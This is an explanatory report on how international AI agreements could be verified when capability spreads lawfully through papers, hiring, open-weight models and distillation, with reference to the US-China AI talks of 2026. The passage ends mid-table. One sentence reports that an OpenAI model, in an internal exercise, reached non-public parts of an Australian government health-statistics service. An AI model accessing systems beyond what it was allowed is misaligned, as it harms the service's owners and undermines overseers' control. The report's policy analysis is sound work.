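# Verifying international AI agreements when most capability diffusion is lawful and unobserved

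## What does it mean to verify an AI agreement, and where do such agreements stand?

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises between states about how they will build or use the technology. A state might promise to keep its training runs below a certain size, test models before release, report accidents, or leave decisions about the use of force to people. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping its promise. The idea comes from arms control, where governments that distrusted each other still signed treaties, partly because each could check whether the other was complying.

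*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) defines verification more narrowly, as the ability to detect non-compliance on the assumption that the other side is trying to hide it. It calls for detection that is reliable and comes before the violator has gained any real lead. This standard is demanding, because inspectors who need four months to notice a forbidden three-month training run will find it only after the model exists.

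Verification ends with a judgement about whether a state is complying. Enforcement is what a government does next, such as imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement, and Wasil and colleagues leave it to future work. A state can catch another cheating and still lack the will to respond. Trust, by contrast, is a belief about how another government behaves when nobody checks. Verification can replace only some of this trust, because somebody still has to believe that the inspectors are honest and that nobody has tampered with their instruments.

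### Declared and undeclared activity

Agreements with serious verification usually begin with declarations, which are formal reports from each state to the other parties or to an inspectorate (the body that does the checking). The inspectorate then has two jobs.

Verifiers have to check that declared activity is as described. Suppose a state declares a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. Inspectors then have a place to visit and a specific claim to test. They can count the racks, compare the power supply with what 20,000 chips would draw, and ask for records of what the chips have been doing.

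Verifiers also have to look for undeclared activity, which is activity that the agreement required the state to report but that it did not. This is much harder because there is no address to visit, and the area to search is a whole country, or several if the state has allies. A search that finds nothing does not rule out a hidden site, and how much it lowers the probability of one depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden data centre, and that its search would find such a site half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance is still about 11%. If the search would succeed nine times in ten, the chance drops to about 2%. In practice nobody knows the success rate, because calculating it would require knowing how many sites were missed.

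Wasil and colleagues build their survey around a similar pair of violations: unauthorised data centres, and unauthorised training runs inside known data centres. This pair does not exactly match the distinction between declared and undeclared activity, because a forbidden training run in a declared data centre is undeclared activity at a declared site. Counting the racks there will not reveal it.

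### What goes into a model and what comes out

Building an advanced AI model takes chips, data, training methods and skilled people. "Compute" usually means the chips and the arithmetic they do, and engineers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that make up the finished model. When run, the model produces outputs such as text or computer code.

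All of these can cross a border. A chip shipped as freight leaves a customs entry, but a company can also rent chips that stay abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips for rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Data and weights are files. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and copying them leaves the original intact. Outputs leave through ordinary customer accounts, and a rival can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Methods travel in papers and code, and also as tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people pick up by working together and carry with them when they cross a border.

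Capability diffusion is the spread, by any of these routes, of the ability to build or run advanced AI. A lawful channel is a route that is legal where it is used.

### Ten methods of verification

The ten methods that Wasil and colleagues describe are still a useful first overview of what inspectors could do. Wasil and colleagues sort the methods by how much cooperation each one needs. National technical means need none from the suspected state. Access-dependent methods need that state to let inspectors in, and hardware-dependent methods need rules about chip design, which also involve the manufacturers.

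| Class | Method | What it could bring to light |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Large data centres and chip factories, from their buildings, cooling equipment and heat |
| | Whistleblowers | Sites and projects that insiders know about |
| | Energy monitoring | Power use on the scale of a large cluster of chips |
| | Customs data analysis | Imports of chips beyond what declared sites need |
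| | Financial intelligence | Large or odd purchases of AI hardware |
| Access-dependent | Data centre inspections | The size of a site and whether it follows the hardware rules |
| | Chip factory inspections | How many chips a plant makes, and of what kind |
| | AI developer inspections | Forbidden projects, through interviews, documents, training records and perhaps code |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Where advanced chips are |
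| | Chip-based reporting | Use of chips for unauthorised purposes |

The first class, national technical means, is broader here than in arms control, where the term mostly meant satellites and other sensors. Wasil and colleagues also include informants and bank records, and they count grid data that a government gets through espionage as part of energy monitoring.

Several of the methods have a record in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan its visits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information brings in. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million in 2016 to settle the case. Neither precedent fully applies to AI agreements. The US government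 protected the Merrill Lynch whistleblowers who reported to it, but an engineer in a secret state project would be informing on their own government to a foreign one.

Energy monitoring can give outsiders a rough estimate of how much computation a data centre does, because the number of operations it performs per joule is roughly constant. Wasil and colleagues cite an estimate that the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, a plausible figure for the chips of that time, such a run would use about 3.3 × 10¹³ joules, or 9 gigawatt-hours. Over three months, that is a steady draw of a little more than 4 megawatts, which many factories also use. If the chips are twice as efficient as the outsider assumes, the same amount of energy could power a run twice as large. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements may catch only large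 violations.

They also describe how a state could evade these methods. It could put a data centre underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, build next to a power station to mask the electricity use, or buy through shell companies. It could also keep the project small so that few people can leak, and make its own chips so that none pass through customs. They propose layering the methods, as in the Swiss cheese model, so that each covers gaps in the others. But the gaps may overlap. An underground site beside a power station, filled with domestically made chips, would evade satellites, electricity monitoring and customs analysis all at once. A state could move partway in that direction without planning to cheat. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy under licence while it tried to build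 up its own supply, AsiaOne reports. Bessent also thought China was probably many years behind, so customs data may keep some of its value for a while.

Wasil and colleagues called their survey an initial step rather than a comprehensive overview, and noted that some of the hardware methods still needed research and had no real-world track record. Later researchers have extended the survey, especially on chips.

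### The US-China talks of 2026

Nothing the United States and China have publicly agreed so far calls for any of these methods. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, however, they agreed to launch a new round of discussions on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials valued the talks for the insight they would give Washington into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China has an equally good reason to withhold that information during the talks.

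On September 20, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, after a three-day summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

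The U.S. and Chinese announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ a little. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue" and says the next exchange will take place "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference in terms hardly matters for a dialogue, but a treaty limiting AI would need a single definition of what it limits.

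The vagueness of the incident channel matters more. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what should follow an alert. The same article mentions a good test case. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. It is unclear whether Washington would have to notify Beijing of such an incident, or how Beijing would find out if it didn't, so a duty to report incidents immediately faces the problem of undeclared activity.

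Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent, for the American side, hoped to set up a channel for notifying risks and to exchange norms for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. Shared testing norms would let the two governments compare results, though this would not amount to verification.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on November 19, with less substantial results. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on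 "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted by AsiaOne.

None of these accounts mentions verification or testing norms, or reports that the dialogue held its November session. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes noted that the governments had announced no separate date for one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the military promise will work. The promise would be hard to check under any arrangement, because a human who weighs a decision looks much the same from outside, and perhaps even from inside the room, as one who approves whatever the machine proposes.

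On the day of the meeting, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, BigGo Finance reports. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its chip restrictions. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes that the summit left open. The dispute over chips is unlucky for verification, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

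### An engineer changes jobs

Suppose the diplomats succeed anyway. Two countries sign a limit on the size of training runs, and they put all ten methods behind it.

An engineer at a laboratory in one of the two countries spends three years learning how to make large training runs waste less compute, then takes a job with a company in the other country and rebuilds the method there from memory. No chips or files cross the border. If the method is neither a trade secret nor on any export-control list, nobody has broken a law. Governments have records of the engineer's visa application and salary, but not of what the engineer explained to new colleagues.

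The ten methods do not help much here. Satellite images, power readings and customs files show nothing unusual, because nothing they measure has changed. A whistleblower would have no wrongdoing to report. Interviews at the new employer come closest to helping, but inspectors would ask about forbidden training runs, and the company has not done any.

But if the method halves the compute a model needs, the company can now train, within the limit, a model that used to require twice the limit. Its declarations are still true, and inspectors will find no violations. How much the limit still restrains companies depends on how many people make such moves and what they know.

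## How does AI capability spread between countries, and how much of the spread is lawful?

AI capability crosses borders by several routes, such as an engineer rebuilding a training method from memory. The table lists the main routes and who could notice each.

| Channel | What moves | How fast | What trace it leaves, and for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | Written methods, sometimes working programs | Months to reproduce, or years if it takes a lot of compute | Anyone can see the publication, but not who made use of it |
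| Conferences and informal talk | Hints, failed attempts, news that something works | Days | Visas and attendance lists, but no record of what people said |
| Hiring and returning graduates | Tacit knowledge and judgement | Weeks or months into the new job | Governments see visas and payrolls, but only the employer sees what the recruit teaches |
| Investment and joint research | Money, access to plans, shared experience | Months to years | Company registers and co-authored papers, if the owners use their own names |
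| Open-weight models | A finished model | The time a download takes | Anyone can see the release, and the hosting site sees downloads but not later copies |
| Distillation | Some of a finished model's abilities | Weeks to months | The provider sees accounts and prompts, often under false names |

### Papers, code and talk

Reproducing a model is harder than reading how it works. OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Training had taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which few organisations could afford at the time. EleutherAI, an independent research collective that set out to reproduce GPT-3, reached 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. PanGu-α, from the Chinese company Huawei, also fell short. In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, which its developers called comparable to GPT-3.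 The paper had been public for two years by then, but most organisations lacked the compute and people who had trained anything so large.

Later cases went faster. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute.

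In cases like o1, the most valuable thing to spread between countries may be the single fact that the approach works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory has succeeded, others will put money into an idea they would not have risked before. A fact this simple can spread through a conversation at a conference, without a paper.

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives an idea of how much information spreads through conversation between researchers. Buck, who works outside the big companies, often hears good gossip about one of them from friends at another. Some researchers have volunteered things that sounded like leaks of important proprietary information. Such a leak, unlike ordinary shop talk, probably breaks an employment contract, but a foreign government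 has no record of either.

### People and money

Papers leave out much of what a laboratory knows, such as which ideas failed and how to rescue a long training run that is going wrong. The most sought-after researchers know how to judge which ideas to pursue and have experience running enormous experiments, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and part of Shazeer's team at Character.ai. Shazeer has since left for OpenAI. Two days after that move was announced, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic.

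Figures on moves between American companies are easy to find. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that OpenAI employs over 400 people who used to work at Apple. In a lawsuit, Apple accuses OpenAI of using Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. If Apple is right, capability can also spread through job interviews, and in this case that would be unlawful even though the hiring was lawful.

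There is much less data on moves between countries. Epoch AI writes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay, and guesses that pay is part of the reason. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese laboratories. The United States therefore probably gains more people than it loses, but not necessarily more knowledge. Even a small minority of returners could matter a good deal, because an engineer who goes home after five years at a frontier laboratory brings its methods, while a graduate who arrives in California brings general ability.

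Some people's return to China is not entirely voluntary. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Lohn (2026) describes Beijing as using both incentives, such as the Thousand Talents recruitment programme, and pressure, such as Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to push people abroad to go back. Lohn adds that American policies that repelled foreign talent also contributed to these returns.

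Investment and joint research can spread the same kind of knowledge. An investor may ask for a technical briefing before investing, and staff from two countries who share a laboratory learn from the same failures. Company registers and co-author lists should make these links the easiest to trace, but ownership is easy to hide. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. Nobody seems to know how much AI skill spreads through investment.

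### Open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model, change it and study its design. Recipients cannot easily rebuild it, because developers withhold the recipe for the training data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe. Publishing weights is lawful in the United States. According to Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

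Since the transfer itself takes hours, the important factor is the quality of the published models. This is usually measured by lag, the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model reaching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

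Other estimates of the lag range from three to ten months, mostly because they test different things. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can finish. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

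The lag is also longer in hacking skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months in October for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu).

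*How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks, and its findings may partly explain why the numbers differ. Open models trail by roughly four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on the eight with private ones. Developers can train models on public questions or very similar tasks, which probably makes the lag on public benchmarks look shorter than it is.

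In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using a single trend line to measure how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. For reasoning models, it took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek-R1. For agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, it took 4.8 months, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6. They conclude that the time halves with each era, though three eras are not many to fit a trend to. They also still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work over Moonshot's Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their own tests.

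Estimates of how far China trails the United States are easy to misread. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But most of those benchmarks did not test hacking, and the figure Barry published in October is at the low end of Amodei's range.

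All of these lags are measured from the day a company releases a model, but companies have often had the model for months before release. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable. Open models are therefore further behind the laboratories' internal models than behind their released ones.

### Distillation

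To distil a model, a developer sends this "teacher" many prompts and trains a "student" model on the answers, which are more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and nobody objects to this, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, works well up to a point. In figures collected by Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, and a much smaller model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, scored 72.6%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained the same way scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) of R1's output are enough for this kind of training, and MiniMax may have had 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. However, a model trained only on another model's answers tends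 to do worse outside the areas it trained on, and it still needs its own trial-and-error training to reason well in many settings. Epoch AI cautiously guesses that distillation reduces the compute a laboratory needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage but not close it.

OpenAI began complaining about distillation in early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating a further 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). By September, it had named seven Chinese laboratories and published counts for five of them.

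| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's average daily traffic was about half of Alibaba's. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

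Three US agencies went further that month in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) on Chinese distillation campaigns. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, and think the Chinese government probably knows. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But Epoch AI lists release dates of August 7, 2025 for GPT-5 and September 29 for Sonnet 4.5, both after that period. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but R1 was already out in early 2025. The error doesn't disprove the accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

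The exchange counts come from Anthropic's own logs, so Anthropic is well placed to know them, but it also competes with the companies it accuses. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* comes from an American think tank that wants to stop the practice, yet it still labels the counts as allegations by the provider. The Chinese side disputes what the counts mean. In an interview with Chen and Zhang (2026) for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, SenseTime was one of the seven laboratories that Anthropic named.

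The legality of this depends on the step. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the accounts break its terms of service, which is a matter of contract law. The fake identities, stolen credit cards and stolen access keys that Anthropic describes would be crimes in most places, regardless of how the answers were used. Lohn finds it uncertain whether US laws on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage prohibit training a model on the answers. In April 2026, senators introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Lohn thought might help make such techniques explicitly illicit.

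The grey market makes it even harder to say how much of the spread is lawful. Uren reports that people in China buy access to Claude through resellers known as transfer stations, at 70% to 90% below the official price. The customers include professors, students and hobbyists. Some resellers keep prices low by selling their customers' conversations to model developers, and Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought transcripts this way. A company that buys transcripts has not opened a false account and may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

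Distillation is one of the best-recorded channels of diffusion, although its legal status is the most doubtful. But the records belong to a private company, which can see the accounts but not the countries behind them. Most of the 5,380 accounts in the network that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic had to investigate to link them to Moonshot, and another government trying to verify that link would have to trust Anthropic's finding.

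### How much do laboratories keep secret?

Buck leans toward the view that the leading laboratories have few secrets. If so, departing engineers have little to take with them, and most of what a rival needs is already public. Buck guesses that working inside a frontier company would currently help about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median. Buck thinks that advances in algorithms and design have been the least important kind of inside knowledge, mainly because open-weight models are not far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data.

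Buck lists several exceptions. OpenAI kept the work that became o1 to itself for about ten months. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which developers can use to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them.

Buck was asking what would help a well-connected safety researcher make AI go well, so the figure of 2.5 months covers something narrower than the ability to build a model. An engineer trying to train a competing model in another country needs other things, and probably has fewer contacts at the leading companies. Buck also concedes in a footnote that open-weight developers have probably distilled a lot, so their scores hide how far behind their own methods are. This weakens the main evidence, because Moonshot's models may score well partly from learning from Claude's answers, which wouldn't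 require Moonshot to know how Anthropic trained Claude.

The amount of compute followers use for experiments is a better guide to what they know. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. A laboratory that could copy the leaders' methods would not need to do this. Followers seem to learn the general direction from published results, but still have to find out for themselves what works.

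According to Lohn, extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, are hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience that engineers hold in their heads. Lohn expects this knowledge to become much easier to steal as companies write it down for AI agents to use.

High salaries are weaker evidence of tacit knowledge than they seem, because a company may be paying for a researcher's future ideas or for the colleagues who will follow. Buck and Lohn differ little in practice, since a laboratory can have few secrets that would fit in an email and still have great skill in carrying out what everyone knows. "Nothing stays secret forever", Cloutier and colleagues write, but the question is how long it takes for a secret to spread, and hiring someone from the right team shortens that time.

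### Flow in the other direction

A small capability gap between two countries does not prove that one has been copying the other, as one comparison shows. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on January 27, 2026, scored 148 on the Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150, a difference well inside the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. By these estimates, Moonshot got almost the same result with about an eleventh of the compute.

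Distillation, published methods, recruits from other laboratories or Moonshot's own ideas could have made up the difference, and the score would look the same in each case. Some of the difference may not need such an explanation. By the same estimates, Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 147, so developers evidently differ a lot in how much compute they waste.

The gap has also not changed as simple copying would suggest. According to SCSP, the lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. It grew during a year when, if the US agencies are right, Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. SCSP recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains and accepts that benchmark data alone cannot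 separate them from the effects of distillation.

DeepSeek published the methods behind some of those gains. Its multi-head latent attention reduces the memory that a model needs while running, and its GRPO reduces the computation needed to train a model by trial and error. Hannas and Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote in 2019 that China's reputation as a copycat was overstated and that it could innovate on its own terms. Researchers at two laboratories who have read the same papers may also reach the same idea independently.

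American companies also draw on work done elsewhere. Large laboratories still follow the academic literature and can copy from open models as easily as anyone else, as Epoch AI notes. Chinese companies have taken the lead in open-weight models from American ones, and even major US companies now use Chinese models, according to Lohn, because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic. Augusto Marietti, who heads the software company Kong, told Axios in July that use of open-weight models had surged because the flagship ones were "too expensive". An agreement that obliged states to report capability arriving from abroad would therefore require the United States to report a good deal.

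### Is most of the spread lawful?

Hannas and Chang judged that the main practices by which AI technology reached China were not illegal, and that many of the transfers, possibly most, were unmonitored and unknown outside China. This is the best-known basis for the claim that most diffusion is lawful, but it is an expert judgement about kinds of practice rather than a count of transfers. It also dates from 2019, before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and before anyone was sending hundreds of millions of prompts to a rival's model.

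If every paper read, graduate hired and model downloaded counts as one transfer, lawful transfers must vastly outnumber the rest. But they may not account for most of the capability gained, which matters more to a government worried about a rival's progress. To measure their contribution, someone would have to identify the transfers behind a particular model, determine whether each was legal where it took place, and estimate how good the model would have been without it.

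Nobody has measured how much of the spread is lawful, and the obstacles are unlikely to go away. There is no common unit for an engineer's experience and a million saved conversations. One ministry holds the visa records, another holds the freight records, and an American company holds the prompts. The law differs by country and sometimes depends on who receives the information. Under US rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export (a "deemed export"), while publishing the same information openly generally does not. The developer could answer the hardest part, how much the borrowed material contributed, by training the model again without it, but this would be expensive, and a company accused of distillation has a strong incentive not to publish the result.

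How much of the spread is lawful probably depends on distillation. If distillation contributes as much as the US agencies believe, and courts treat it as theft, a large share of recent Chinese progress relied partly on unlawful means. If Epoch AI's more modest estimate is right, or if training on bought transcripts turns out to be legal, Hannas and Chang's older judgement still roughly holds.

Known cases of theft are of little help in estimating how much of the spread is unlawful. Lohn cites smuggled chips worth billions of dollars and a long record of Chinese hacking of American companies, going back to Operation Aurora in 2009. These cases show that some theft happens on a large scale, but not how common theft is, because only thieves who get caught appear in the record, and a copied file is harder to notice than missing chips. Lohn's testimony includes no case of anyone stealing the weights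 of a frontier model, which may mean that it has not happened or that nobody has noticed.

Lohn thinks the motive for such a theft used to be weak but is growing. Chinese companies could already use American models through the grey market and learn from their answers. But Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, was not on sale to the public when Lohn testified in April 2026. Lohn told the commission that China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do.

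## Which agreements would fail if lawful spread cannot be seen?

A lawful transfer violates an international agreement only if the agreement forbids it. Few proposed AI agreements would forbid an engineer to change jobs or a student to read a paper, so a government that cannot see these things is usually not missing a violation. But it may be missing changes that weaken the agreement. Lawful spread can add capable parties, until a pact between two countries no longer covers everyone who could do what it forbids. It can reduce the hardware needed for a violation, which makes a secret site smaller and easier to hide. It can also make the agreement's definitions outdated, so that a limit on training runs no longer separates dangerous models from the rest.

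How much unseen lawful spread matters depends on what the parties have promised. They might promise to notify each other of incidents, test models before release, limit large training runs, keep capability from third parties, or restrict research.

### Notices and tests

An agreement to notify incidents obliges a state to tell the others when one of its AI systems causes serious harm or nearly does. To detect a state that keeps quiet, the others need evidence that the incident happened and that the government knew, and most of that evidence is in the logs of the developer and the victim. Records of lawful spread, such as visa files and co-author lists, would not help, so a government that lacks them is only slightly worse at detecting violations. But spread does increase the number of laboratories that could have an incident, and some will be in countries that never signed, so a US-China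 channel could cover a shrinking share of incidents even if it worked perfectly.

Notices can also cover training runs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set amount of compute. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, calls this weaker than a limit on capability but says rivals could accept it while they continue to compete. It would suit them only if neither side expected a temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a leader who expected that would want to keep the advantage of surprise. A more efficient method from abroad can bring a run below the threshold, and a country can then leave it undeclared without cheating.

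Agreements on testing have the same weakness. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would face rigorous oversight, including audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. Verifiers would need to know which models are above the threshold and whether each released model is the one that was audited, because a company could skip the audit or swap models afterwards. Knowing who hired whom would not reveal either violation.

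However, a company that learns the engineer's method can bring some of its models below the threshold, and then nobody has to test them. Negotiators could tie the duty to test to a model's abilities instead, but then somebody would have to test each model to find out whether the duty applied. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a tested open-weight model needs a new test each time somebody downloads it and trains it further.

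### Limits on training runs

Verifying a limit on training runs, or a complete pause, requires knowing where the chips are and what they have been computing. A state could violate the limit at a hidden site, at a declared one, or by splitting a run between several sites. A government could detect these violations almost as well without knowing anything about foreign hiring, but it could then badly misjudge how much the limit still restrained anyone.

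Daley treats finding a hidden cluster as a detection problem, and adding up a run split between companies or countries as an accounting problem. Efficiency gains, like the one the engineer brought, are neither, because a run that uses them stays within the limit.

A compute limit can still work after a good deal of spread, though, if negotiators set it according to what the best laboratory in the world could do with that much compute. When that laboratory's methods reach a second one, the second can do no more than the negotiators already assumed. The limit fails if they based it on an ordinary laboratory, or if they underestimated the best laboratory's methods because it kept them secret. New inventions are a bigger problem than the spread of existing methods, because they reduce the safety margin everywhere and then reach everyone through lawful channels.

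Even a well-chosen limit does not preserve the balance between the parties. A government that signed because its companies were more efficient may feel cheated when the other side catches up, although neither side has broken the agreement.

### Bans on transfer and restrictions on research

A ban on passing capability to third parties makes the transfer the violation. If the ban covers only chips and model weights, hiring and teaching are the obvious way around it. If it also covers know-how, verifiers have to observe what people explain to each other, and they would miss most violations if they could not see lawful channels. They would see an open-weight release because it is public, but it gives the capability to every country at once and nobody can take it back.

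It is also hard to say when a state has transferred know-how, because an engineer who takes a job abroad may have moved for the salary. If the ban applies only to transfers that governments arrange, it doesn't cover such moves. If governments must prevent them too, they need some power to stop citizens from taking jobs abroad. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It warns in a post that projects in countries outside an agreement will gain disproportionately if even a few of the researchers who can advance frontier AI move there.

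Restrictions on research depend most on seeing how capabilities spread, because a violation might consist of a few people thinking about a training method and trying it on ordinary computers. Verifiers would have to find out what researchers are working on and what they tell each other. Papers, lectures and job changes that no other agreement covers could then be evidence of a violation, or violations themselves.

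The engineer who carries a compute-saving method abroad would fare differently under each agreement.

| Agreement | Does the engineer's move violate it? | Effect on the agreement | Would hiring records help verifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify incidents | No | One more laboratory could have a serious incident | Hardly |
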